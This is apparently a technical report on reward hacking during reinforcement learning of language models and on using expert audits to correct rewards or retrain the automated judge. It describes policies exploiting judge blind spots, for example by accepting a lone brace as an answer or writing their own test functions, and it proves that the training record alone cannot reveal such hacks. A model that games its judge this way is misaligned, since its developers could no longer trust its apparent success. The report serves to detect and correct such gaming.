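# Expert Audits of an Automated Judge: Correcting Rewards or Retraining the Judge

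## Automated judges, expert audits and the two uses of a label

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train large language models after their initial training on text. The model responds to prompts, a scorer gives each output a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For many tasks the best scorer would be a human expert, but a training run produces too many outputs for experts to read. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics for only 300 steps, and each run still produced 76,800 outputs. Developers therefore use an automated judge to score everything and, when they can, ask experts to check a small sample. They can use these checks to correct the rewards without changing the judge, or to retrain the judge during the run.

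The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Training shifts those probabilities. The judge is the automated scorer, and f is its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual kinds of judge: reward models fit to human preferences, language models that grade, and programs such as unit tests. Each compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

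An audit is a check of one output by an expert, or by a test that is impractical to run on every output, and it produces the label y. The residual, y − f, is the label minus the judge's score. It measures on a single output what Wang and colleagues call the proxy gap, the output's true value minus the value the judge assigns. Scores and labels can be graded, but in the simplest case both are 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

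A blind spot is a kind of output that the judge systematically scores too high or too low. In one crude example, a model that was fine-tuned to grade mathematics and tested by Lyu and colleagues accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of problems. A hack is an output that the judge accepts and the expert rejects. Hacks also occur when the judge is a program. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task in which the policy can write its own test function, which the grader then runs in place of a real test.

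Scores that are too low also do damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. During training, one judge at a strict setting rejected eleven of the model's twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire or Yugoslavia. After 120 steps, the model declined to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which appeared in the training questions. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Auditing only accepted answers would have missed this blind spot, because the judge's errors were among the rejections.

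### From a score to an update

A policy gradient turns scores into a change of the model's parameters. Write π(o) for the probability of an output o on a given prompt and r(o) for its reward. The average reward is the sum of π(o) · r(o) over all possible outputs. Since the gradient of π(o) equals π(o) times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the average reward is the average of

r(o) · ∇ log π(o)

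over outputs that the policy itself produces. The algorithm samples some outputs, computes for each the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the reward, adds up the results and takes a small step. The judge enters only through the number r(o). A hack with reward 1 carries the same weight as a correct output with reward 1, whatever led the judge to accept it.

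Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt, instead of using the raw reward. The policy samples a group of outputs for each prompt, often 8 or 16. Each output's advantage A is its reward minus the group's mean, which some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues write the parameter update, to first order, as a step along the sum of A · ∇ log π(o), which makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

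If the judge accepts 2 outputs in a group of 8, the mean reward is 0.25, so each accepted output has an advantage of 0.75 and each rejected one an advantage of −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.46 gives 1.62 and −0.54. If the judge accepts 6 of the 8, the advantage of an accepted output after the division is only 0.54. If it accepts all 8 or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

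With this division, a hack gets the largest advantage on prompts where other outputs rarely pass. Lyu and colleagues found advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 for accepted outputs on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, and all the exploitation in their runs occurred on hard prompts. Which hack spread first depended as much on the policy as on the judge. For each pattern, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product spread first in all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, whereas the pattern the judge accepted most readily spread first in only 6. The base model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning before the runs. The runs therefore provide little evidence about how often flaws spread without this step.

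### A judge's pass rate pulls away from the rules

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They compare it with other judges, including CUAJudge, a model-based judge that reads many screenshots at once. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images, with GRPO for 75 steps in groups of 8 attempts. The tasks came from three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks: the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system. The judge's verdict on each training attempt served as the reward. OSWorld's own rule-based checks also gave a verdict on each attempt, but this did not influence training.

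With CUAJudge as the reward, CUAJudge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points, averaged over the three parts, while the rule-based pass rate on the same attempts rose by 5.1. CUAJudge's pass rate started 7.4 points below the rule-based rate and ended 17.7 points above it. The two increases were much closer for SeekJudge, whose pass rate rose by 13.7 points while the rule-based rate rose by 9.5.

The comparison is limited because Wan and colleagues measured competitors of their own system, used only 59 training tasks, and relied on rules that are sometimes wrong. On a different benchmark of about 1,000 attempts, they compared the rules with a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a person review the 71 disagreements blind. The reviewer sided with the judge in 48, which puts known rule errors at roughly 5% of attempts. That is too few to explain a 25-point divergence, unless training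 happened to steer the agent towards correct solutions that the rules mark as failures. Results on held-out tasks are mixed. Under the rule-based checks, the agent trained on CUAJudge succeeded on 25.1% of them, compared with 30.2% for the agent trained on the rules. With another base model, the agent trained on CUAJudge did slightly better, 24.5% to 22.9%.

When questions have exact answers, there is little doubt about whether the judge is wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of a judge that sees no reference answer, then used a frozen copy of the judge to grade their wrong answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. A control run used the same data and algorithm but exact match as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points and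 the judge's grade inflation stayed flat, so the increase in the first run came from training against the judge.

### One training step in numbers

In this example, a training step has 1,000 outputs. The judge accepts all 500 correct outputs and rejects 400 wrong ones. The other 100 are hacks. Experts audit outputs chosen at random, each with probability p = 0.05.

| Output | Number | Judge's score f | Label y | Residual y − f | Expected audits |
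|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Hack | 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Wrong, rejected | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All (mean or total) | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 50 |

The judge's mean reward is 0.6 and the true mean is 0.5. If advantages are measured relative to the mean over all 1,000 outputs, the judge's scores give every hack an advantage of 0.4, the same as a correct output. True labels would give each hack −0.5, so the judge's error makes training reinforce hacks instead of discouraging them.

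The judge rewards the 500 and the 100 equally, because its reward depends only on how many outputs it accepts, but their ratio can still change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the same three groups under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automated checks. It shows that the share of hacks among accepted outputs can rise or fall, depending on how an update that favours one group affects the others through shared parameters. In its simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved when hacks began as a tenth of accepted outputs, improved and then declined when they began as three tenths, and fell from the start when they began as half. Hacks make up one sixth of accepted outputs in the example above.

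Moya and colleagues also built a language-model task in which the collapse is nearly total. A small model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The task was designed as a trap, and training started from an equal mix of hacks and correct outputs, so these figures describe an extreme case rather than a typical one.

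### Why the training record cannot replace an audit

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the 100 hacks by studying the run alone, without expert audits. This holds even if the observer has every prompt, output and judge score, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Their judge accepts all correct outputs, so any output it rejects must be wrong, but the record is consistent with any division of the accepted outputs into correct ones and hacks.

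The proof compares a run in which all 600 accepted outputs are correct with a run in which 100 of them are hacks. The runs differ only in that hidden truth, and both begin with the same policy and the same random draws. The policy therefore samples the same outputs, the judge returns the same scores and the algorithm makes the same update, because none of these steps depends on which outputs are hacks. The updated policies are identical, so the same argument applies to every later step of training. Since the two records match, any monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either run, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

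Knowing that hacks exist does not help to find them. Let R be the judge's verdict and c the true correctness, and suppose we replace c with R − c. Rejected outputs stay wrong, but among the accepted outputs the 500 correct ones become hacks and the 100 hacks become correct. By the same reasoning, the record is unchanged. A monitor that labels an accepted output therefore gives the same label in both cases and is right in exactly one. Its error probabilities in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

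Moya and colleagues call control selective when a correction to the update makes hacks less probable without making correct outputs less probable. The swap shows that a controller that uses only the record cannot be selective in both cases. It applies the same correction before and after the swap, so the policy moves in the same way. But selective control must lower the probability of the 100 and not the 500 under the original truth, and do the reverse under the swapped truth, and no single change to the policy can do both. The result also covers a common safeguard, a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the probability of hacks can change, but it does not distinguish hacks from correct outputs among those accepted.

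These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the truth may be, so a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. For example, someone who knows that a lone brace is never a correct answer to a mathematics problem can rule out the possible truths in which it is. But that knowledge comes from outside the judge's feedback, and more feedback from the same judge does not supply it. Dropping the assumption that the judge accepts every correct output does not help either, because it only adds more possible truths.

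### About 50 labels

Each label from an audit brings outside knowledge about one output into the run and rules out every possible truth that contradicts it. In the example, the experts return about 50 labels per step, including about 5 on hacks and about 20 on rejected outputs. The labels on rejected outputs all have a residual of zero, but a developer cannot know that in advance, and a blind spot like the one about former capitals shows up only on rejected outputs.

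Expert labels on 50 of a step's 1,000 outputs directly settle only those 50, but they can inform the treatment of the other 950 in two ways. Because the audited outputs are chosen at random with a known probability, their labels can represent the whole step on average, and the developer can use them for reward correction, which changes the rewards but not the judge. Alternatively, the developer can use them for a refit, which updates the judge during the run so that it scores similar outputs differently from then on.

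## Correcting rewards with audits while the judge stays fixed

A reward correction keeps the judge's score on every output and adds a term wherever experts have checked one. Let Z be 1 if experts audit an output and 0 if they do not, and let p be the probability of that audit. The corrected reward is

r = f + (Z/p)(y − f).

Every output receives the judge's score as its reward, and an audited output also receives its residual divided by p, the probability of an audit. This division, called inverse-propensity weighting, lets the audited outputs also represent the ones that nobody checked. With p = 0.05, each audited output's residual is multiplied by twenty.

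In the example of 1,000 outputs, an unaudited hack earns a reward of 1, and an audited hack earns 1 + 20 · (0 − 1) = −19. Experts audit 5% of hacks, so the average reward for a hack is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−19) = 0, which is the expert's label. A correct output that the judge accepts earns 1 with or without an audit, because its residual is zero. The formula also corrects scores that are too low. If the judge rejects a correct answer, that answer earns 0 without an audit and 20 with one, for an average of 1.

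### Why the average equals the expert's label

For any single output, the score f and the label y are fixed, and only Z is random. Z equals 1 with probability p, so Z/p averages to 1, and the average of r is f + (y − f) = y. The judge's score cancels, so the average is y however bad the judge is.

The result also applies to training because the policy gradient multiplies each reward by ∇ log π(o), which does not depend on whether experts audited the output. Averaged over the possible audits, r · ∇ log π(o) equals y · ∇ log π(o), so the average update is the same as if the developer had labelled all 1,000 outputs.

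Across the whole step, about 5 audited hacks contribute −95 and about 95 unaudited hacks contribute +95. The 500 correct outputs contribute 500, so the mean reward is 0.5, the correct value. This is an average over audit draws, and in a particular step the experts may find two hacks or nine. The proof uses only each output's 0.05 probability of being audited, so the audits need not be independent. For example, the experts could audit exactly 50 of the 1,000 outputs, drawn at random.

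### What the proof requires

The developer has to know p, and p has to be above zero. Suppose the developer plans to audit 5% of outputs, but experts return only four of every five labels. The true probability is then 0.04, and if the developer still divides by 0.05, a hack earns 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2 on average instead of 0. An output with p = 0 always keeps the judge's score. If the developer audits only accepted outputs, for example, wrongly rejected answers like those about former capitals stay uncorrected.

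The audit probability can vary between outputs. A developer can audit suspicious-looking outputs half the time and the rest rarely, as long as each residual is divided by the probability that applied to it. A hack with p = 0.5 receives a reward of −1 when audited and 1 otherwise, which again averages to 0.

The audit draw must not depend on the still unseen label. Suppose reviewers may skip outputs they cannot settle, and they return labels for hacks half as often as for other outputs because hacks are harder to settle. The average reward of a hack is then 0.5. The developer would hardly notice the problem from the number of labels, which would fall from about 50 to between 47 and 48 per step. Replacing each skipped output with another would restore the number of labels, but the bias would remain.

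The correction also depends on the expert being right, because the average reward equals the expert's label even when that label is wrong. If experts miss a fifth of the hacks they check, hacks earn 0.2 on average. A hack that fools the expert every time has a residual of zero, so no number of audits will lower its reward.

The judge must not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. If it has memorised the labels of the audited outputs, its residuals on those outputs are zero and the correction disappears, even though its scores on other outputs may be as wrong as before. A judge that stays fixed during the run meets this condition for all new outputs. The problem arises when developers also retrain the judge on the audits.

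Finally, the update has to be linear in the reward. Subtracting the group's mean is linear and causes no bias, but dividing by the group's standard deviation is not linear. Clipping is not linear either, and a developer might add it because −19 looks like a mistake. If the training code clips rewards to between 0 and 1, an audited hack earns 0 and an unaudited one earns 1. The average is then 0.95, so almost all of the correction is lost.

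### Double robustness and the origins of the formula

Statisticians call estimators of this form doubly robust. The formula has two ingredients that could be wrong, the judge's score and the audit probability, and the average comes out right if either is right. Suppose the true probability is p but the developer divides by q. The average reward then misses the label by

(f − y)(1 − p/q).

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if the judge agrees with the expert or if q equals p. In medical or economic data, where people drop out of a study for unknown reasons, researchers have to estimate p, so it is valuable that either condition is enough. A developer who chooses the audits with a random number generator knows p and can set q equal to it. The second factor is then zero, and the average is right even if the judge is wrong. A better judge still reduces noise, because it makes the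 residuals smaller.

The division by p comes from survey sampling. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952 for surveys that select some units with higher probability than others. In training without a judge, their estimator gives the reward (Z/p) · y. A correct output receives 20 in the 5% of cases where an expert checks it and 0 otherwise. The average is right, but most correct outputs receive nothing in a given step. Survey statisticians reduce this problem with a difference estimator. They add up a proxy value that they have for every unit, then add the weighted differences between the true and proxy values for the sampled units. Using the judge's score as the proxy gives the corrected reward.

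Medical researchers came to the same formula through missing data. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, trace how researchers have long used surrogate outcomes, such as the peak level of a heart enzyme in the blood as a stand-in for damage to the heart muscle. They build on an estimator that James Robins and colleagues proposed in 1994, which weights the observed outcomes by 1/p and subtracts a term based on the surrogate. For a mean, with the judge's score in that term, each output contributes

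(Z/p) · y − ((Z − p)/p) · f,

and multiplying out gives f + (Z/p)(y − f). Robins and colleagues also worked out which function of the surrogate is best to use. It is the average true outcome among cases with the same surrogate and covariates. In the example, a developer who knows nothing about an output except that the judge accepted it would replace the score of 1 with 5/6, since 500 of the 600 accepted outputs are correct. This replacement affects only the noise, because any score gives the right average.

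Prediction-powered inference applies the idea to machine learning. A researcher has a few labelled cases, many unlabelled ones and a model that predicts labels for all of them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes the basic method, which adds the loss on the true labels to the loss on the predictions for unlabelled cases, then subtracts the loss on the predictions for labelled cases. The two prediction terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased for any model. In the example, the method adds the mean residual of −0.1 to the judge's mean reward of 0.6, giving 0.5.

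Angelopoulos and colleagues add a factor λ that weights the predictions. In this report's notation, the reward becomes λf + (Z/p)(y − λf). Setting λ = 1 gives the corrected reward, and λ = 0 gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The reward averages to y for any λ fixed in advance, so the developer can choose λ to reduce noise.

These methods were built to estimate one fixed quantity, and their standard form requires labelled and unlabelled cases from the same distribution. A policy in training produces a different distribution of outputs after every update. The corrected reward accounts for this change because the developer audits a new sample of outputs at each step. Labels from earlier steps cannot automatically be reused, because they describe an earlier policy's outputs.

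### Overwriting the judge's score

A simpler method replaces the judge's score with the expert's label wherever there is one. The reward is then f + Z(y − f), which is the corrected reward without the division by p. Its average is f + p(y − f), so it corrects only a fraction p of the judge's error. At p = 0.05, a hack that the judge scores 1 and the expert labels 0 still gets an average reward of 0.95, so the policy's incentive to produce it barely changes.

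Overwriting keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and gives each audited output the correct reward, but the 95 unaudited hacks still get 1. The corrected reward offsets this by giving the audited hacks rewards far below the correct value. Clipping the corrected reward, or letting the judge memorise the audited labels, makes it equivalent to overwriting.

### Correcting with estimated error rates

Developers can also use the labels to estimate how often the judge errs and then adjust all its scores by the same rule. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the judge as a noisy channel with two error rates. The false-positive rate a is the chance that it accepts a wrong output, and the false-negative rate b is the chance that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct output then scores 1 − b and a wrong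 one scores a. Solving for the true reward gives the corrected score

(f − a)/(1 − a − b).

If the two rates are accurate and apply equally to all outputs, this score averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones.

In the example, the judge accepts 100 of the 500 wrong outputs and rejects no correct ones, so a = 0.2 and b = 0. The 50 audits would show this, because about 5 of the 25 wrong outputs among them are hacks. After the correction, accepted outputs get a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1 and rejected ones get −0.25. The average reward over all 500 wrong outputs is then 0, but every hack still gets 1.

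| Output | Judge's score | Overwriting, on average | Error-rate correction | Audit correction, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of all 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.595 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean reward is correct, but the policy still has the wrong incentive because the model of the judge does not fit. The model assumes that every wrong output has the same 20% chance of acceptance. If that were true, the policy could not learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. But a judge may consistently accept a particular kind of wrong output, and the policy can learn to produce that kind. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and note that real errors can depend on an output's content. They cite tests in which model-based judges wrongly accepted between 35% and 66.8% of answers that began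 with a phrase announcing a step-by-step solution. When error rates vary in this way, their formula corrects for the average rate but leaves a bias, which is larger the more closely the errors match changes the policy can make.

The correction only shifts and rescales the judge's two possible scores. If GRPO's normalisation includes division by the standard deviation, it undoes both changes, and the corrected update is identical to the uncorrected one. Cai and colleagues avoid this by passing the corrected scores directly to the training algorithm in place of the normalised advantages.

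Their second method needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies ∇ log π(o) by b for an accepted output and by b − 1 for a rejected one. These weights average to zero for correct outputs and to −(1 − a − b) for wrong ones, so the average update lowers the probability of wrong outputs. In the example, accepted outputs get a weight of 0 and rejected ones −1, so hacks and correct outputs again get the same weight.

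To estimate b during the run, Cai and colleagues send a random fraction of rejected outputs to a small language model for a second opinion, then divide the number of reversals by that fraction. This applies Horvitz-Thompson weighting to a count. Checking rejections is sensible because, in an analysis of mathematics training data that they cite, more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct, and formatting often caused the mistake.

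In mathematics training with artificial and real judge errors, both methods improved on uncorrected training. Cai and colleagues report that both methods also worked when the artificial errors broke the assumption of constant rates. If a checker's errors come from formatting and are fairly haphazard, two estimated error rates may be enough, and estimating them takes far fewer labels than a correction for each output. But this approach works poorly against a hack that spreads. By the end of plain GRPO training in the digit task of Moya and colleagues, the judge accepted over 99% of wrong outputs. The denominator 1 − a − b was then about 0.006, so small errors in the estimated rates would have changed the reward enormously.

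### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues correct the update instead of the individual rewards. Because their judge's only errors are hacks, the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct output plus the probability of a hack. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability, which training on the judge follows, and let h be the gradient of the hack probability. Then g − h is the gradient of the probability of a correct output, which training should follow.

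The developer estimates h from the audits. Experts check each accepted output with a known probability. Each hack they find contributes its ∇ log π(o) divided by that probability, and all other outputs contribute zero. The developer averages these contributions over every output in the batch, including the unaudited ones. For this judge the residual is −1 on hacks and 0 elsewhere, so the corrected reward produces the update g − h on average.

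Subtracting some multiple of h has a side effect when hacks and correct outputs share parameters. A step that makes hacks less likely can also make correct outputs less likely, particularly if both have the same format. Moya and colleagues therefore remove from h the part that points along g:

v = h − (g · h / |g|²) g.

They then train along g − λv, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because v is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change the acceptance probability to first order, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct outputs. If λ|v|² is larger than g · h, the correction outweighs the judge's push towards hacks. The full update then lowers the probability of hacks and raises that of correct outputs, a selective control that the training record alone cannot guarantee.

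The theorem behind this result has a demanding coverage assumption. It takes a fixed set of audited outputs and requires that the policy never produces a hack outside that set at any point during training. Under this assumption and a lower limit on the strength of the correction, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of hacks q among accepted outputs obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt)).

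Here t is training time, D is an upper limit on how hard the judge's rewards push towards hacks, and κ measures how effective the correction can be. The initial share of hacks decays exponentially, and the bound settles at a level that is lower when the correction is stronger.

No realistic audit covers every possible hack, but partial coverage can work. After the projection, the direction computed from audited hacks must have a positive inner product with the direction computed from all hacks, and this must remain true as the policy changes. In a small simulation with a neural policy and fixed audit sets, the final probability of hacks stayed high when the sets contained few hacks and fell close to zero as coverage grew. Random audits of each new batch avoid permanent gaps because every accepted output has some chance of being checked. They make the estimate of h correct on average, though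 the estimate from a single batch can still point the wrong way.

The assumption that the judge never rejects a correct output also matters. If the judge rejects some correct outputs, the projection protects only accepted outputs, and overall correctness can fall as the policy stops producing correct answers that the judge rejects. The corrected reward avoids this problem when experts also audit rejected outputs.

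### The correction on the digit task

Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit task with the misleading hints. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, for 20 rounds with 16 outputs each. The percentages below are from test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Audit probability for accepted outputs | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
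| GRPO alone | – | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With projected correction | 1 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With projected correction | 0.5 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With projected correction | 0.25 | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| With unprojected correction | 1 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| With unprojected correction | 0.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| With unprojected correction | 0.25 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

The judge accepted outputs from every trained model at almost the same rate, so the developer could not have used its pass rate to tell which models had learned the task. When a quarter of accepted outputs were audited, the projected correction used an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 under full auditing, and correctness was only two points lower. Auditing half the accepted outputs did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, but results varied by several points between runs, so the difference is little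 evidence that auditing fewer outputs is better.

The projection sped up improvement but did not lead to a better final result. The unprojected correction ended at least as high at all three audit probabilities. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts reached 85.0% after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it. At that point, acceptance had fallen below its starting value in four of the five unprojected runs, a side effect the projection is meant to prevent. The two methods used different numbers of audits, so the comparison does not show which makes better use of each label.

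The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of labels can reverse a collapse, but the task was favourable. The demonstrations taught the model one main way to cheat, copying the hint, so auditing a single hack helped suppress most of the others. If a policy had many unrelated hacks, each audit would generalise to fewer of them. The starting model also already solved 30.5% of the problems, so the correction had correct solutions to reinforce.

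It also doesn't directly test the corrected reward, because Moya and colleagues rescaled the correction in each round to at least the length of the optimiser's own step. With the same audit probability p for all accepted outputs, the factor 1/p cancels in this rescaling. The audits determined the direction of the correction but not its size, so the policy never received the equivalent of a −19 reward.

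### The same correction in preference training

Some developers train on comparisons between two outputs instead of scores for single outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by adjusting the policy so that the preferred output in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other. The judge picks the better output, and an audit is a human comparison of the same pair.

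Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, carry the correction over to this setting with a method called Debiased DPO. It works on the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

average loss with the judge's labels − average of w · (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label).

The first average is over the large set of judge-labelled pairs, and the second is over the small set with human labels. When the judge and the human agree on a pair, the difference in the second average is zero for that pair. Averaging over the small set separately replaces dividing by p. The weight w adjusts for human-labelled pairs that came from a different model, and equals 1 when both sets have the same source.

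A related method in the same work corrects the estimated probability that people prefer the policy's outputs to a reference model's. Xia and colleagues show that the underlying estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it is consistent if either the model of human preferences or the model that generated the human-labelled pairs is correct.

Xia and colleagues also compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on a mixture of the two kinds of label. In one experiment, they trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then supplied the original labels for a random 20% of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture produced reviews that were more positive than the starting model's in 83.9% of comparisons. Debiased DPO reached 93.3%, and DPO trained entirely on the original labels reached 96.1%.

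The correction recovered most of the performance lost to the bad labels, but the errors in this test were random flips, and the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini, a language model. Random flips weaken the preference for positive reviews without favouring any particular kind of bad output. The test therefore shows that the correction makes better use of a few clean labels than mixing does, but not how well it works when a judge consistently overrates one kind of bad output. Debiased DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its labels cover only the outputs in that set, while the policy may come to prefer outputs that no human has compared.

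## The noise each use of audits adds to training

The corrected reward is right on average, but in any one step it depends on which outputs the experts happen to check. In the running example, the reward for a hack averages 0, but each hack earns either 1 or −19, and the policy learns from those individual values.

The audit indicator Z has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of Z/p is (1 − p)/p. The score and the label of a given output are fixed, so auditing adds to its reward a variance of

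((1 − p)/p)(y − f)².

Outputs on which the judge and the expert agree add no noise. At p = 0.05 the first factor is 19, so each hack's reward has a variance of 19 and a standard deviation of about 4.4.

If the audits are independent, these variances add. The 100 hacks contribute 1,900, and dividing by 1,000² gives the batch's mean reward a variance of 0.0019, or a standard deviation of about 0.044. Without the correction, the judge's mean is too high by 0.1 at every step. The correction removes that bias but adds a random error that changes from step to step. Over 40 steps with a similar mix of outputs, the standard deviation of the average random error would shrink to about 0.007, while the judge's uncorrected error would still be 0.1.

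If a developer drops the judge and uses only the audits, with the reward (Z/p) · y, the noise comes from the 500 correct outputs instead of the 100 hacks, and the standard deviation of the batch mean is about 0.097. Part of the difference between training with and without the judge arises because the number of audits varies. If the experts check exactly 50 outputs each time, the standard deviation is 0.069 without the judge and 0.041 with it.

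The batch mean understates the problem, because the policy responds to how hacks score relative to other outputs. If the experts catch k of the 100 hacks, the average reward of a hack is 1 − 0.2k and the batch mean is 0.6 − 0.02k. With five caught, these take their correct values of 0 and 0.5. With two caught, they are 0.6 and 0.56, so the step still favours hacks. The experts catch two or fewer in about 12% of steps. In some other steps they catch nine, and the average reward of a hack is −0.8.

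GRPO spreads this noise to outputs that nobody checked. In a group of 8 with one correct output, one hack and six rejected outputs, the mean reward is 0.25 if the hack isn't audited, and each rejected output has an advantage of −0.25. If an expert catches the hack, the mean falls to −2.25 and each rejected output's advantage rises to +2.25, so that training step makes six wrong outputs more likely. Averaged over the random choice of which outputs to audit, each rejected output's advantage is −0.125, the correct value.

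### A tuned weight on the judge

Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply the predictions by a weight λ, which can reduce the noise without causing bias. The variance of an output becomes ((1 − p)/p)(y − λf)². In the example, each correct output contributes 19(1 − λ)² and each hack 19λ². The total is smallest at λ = 5/6, the share of correct outputs among those the judge accepts. This value lowers the standard deviation of the batch mean from 0.044 to 0.040.

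The gain is small because the judge in the example is fairly good. If a judge never rejects a correct output, the variance is proportional to the number of hacks under the full correction (λ = 1) and to the number of correct outputs when the judge is dropped (λ = 0). The full correction is therefore noisier than dropping the judge once hacks outnumber correct outputs. After the collapse in Moya and colleagues' digit task, 97.2% of outputs were hacks and 2.2% were correct. At those rates, the full correction would have 44 times the variance of dropping the judge, and the best λ would be about 0.02.

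*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method without a tuned weight, reports a milder case from an analysis of deforestation. With a weaker prediction model, the method needed 40 labels to reach a significant result, while an analysis that ignored the predictions needed 35.

For a mean, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best weight as

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f)),

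where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. The corrected reward uses the judge's score on all outputs, labelled or not, and in that case the factor 1 + n/N drops out. The formula then gives 0.2/0.24 = 5/6 in the example. In their simulations, with 10,000 unlabelled cases and three levels of prediction error, the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than either λ = 0 or λ = 1.

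But a developer has to estimate the covariance from the few labels available. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much this worsens the estimate. Using the same labels to choose the weight λ and to compute the estimate introduces a bias, and the usual formulas then understate the variance. Cross-fitting removes the bias by using each half of the labels to set the weight for the other half, then averaging the two results.

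Even then, the tuned estimate is noisier than one from the labels alone if the judge's scores barely correlate with the labels. For normally distributed data and n labels, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the tuned estimate to be less noisy, or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting. With 50 labels, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.21. The correlation is 0.82 in the running example and about 0.01 in the collapsed digit model. Accept-or-reject scores are far from normal, so the thresholds are only a rough guide here.

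During training, the developer can easily avoid this problem by setting λ from the labels of earlier steps, which don't depend on the current audit draw. If the policy has changed since those steps, λ will be somewhat off, but this adds only noise, not bias.

### The shared error of a refit

A refit also depends on which outputs the experts happened to check, but here that chance selection changes the judge itself. Suppose the 100 hacks have the same format as 100 of the correct outputs, and the judge cannot tell the two apart. The right score for this format is 0.5. In one step the experts audit about 10 of the 200 outputs, and a refit sets the format's score to the average of their labels. That average has a standard deviation of 0.16. If 7 of the 10 audited outputs happen to be correct, all 200 get a score of 0.7, and so does every later output in this format until the next refit.

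With reward correction, the average reward of the same 200 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.22 in a single step, so the correction is noisier at first. But each step brings new audits. After 20 steps, the average error of the correction is down to about 0.05, while a judge refit once at the start still has the error from its 10 labels. This comparison favors the correction, which has by then used 200 labels on this format. A judge refit on 200 labels would have a standard deviation of only 0.035, so refitting can make good use of labels. However, the refit judge's remaining error has the same sign and size on every output of the kind, so it does not average out within a batch or across steps and acts like a bias until the next refit.

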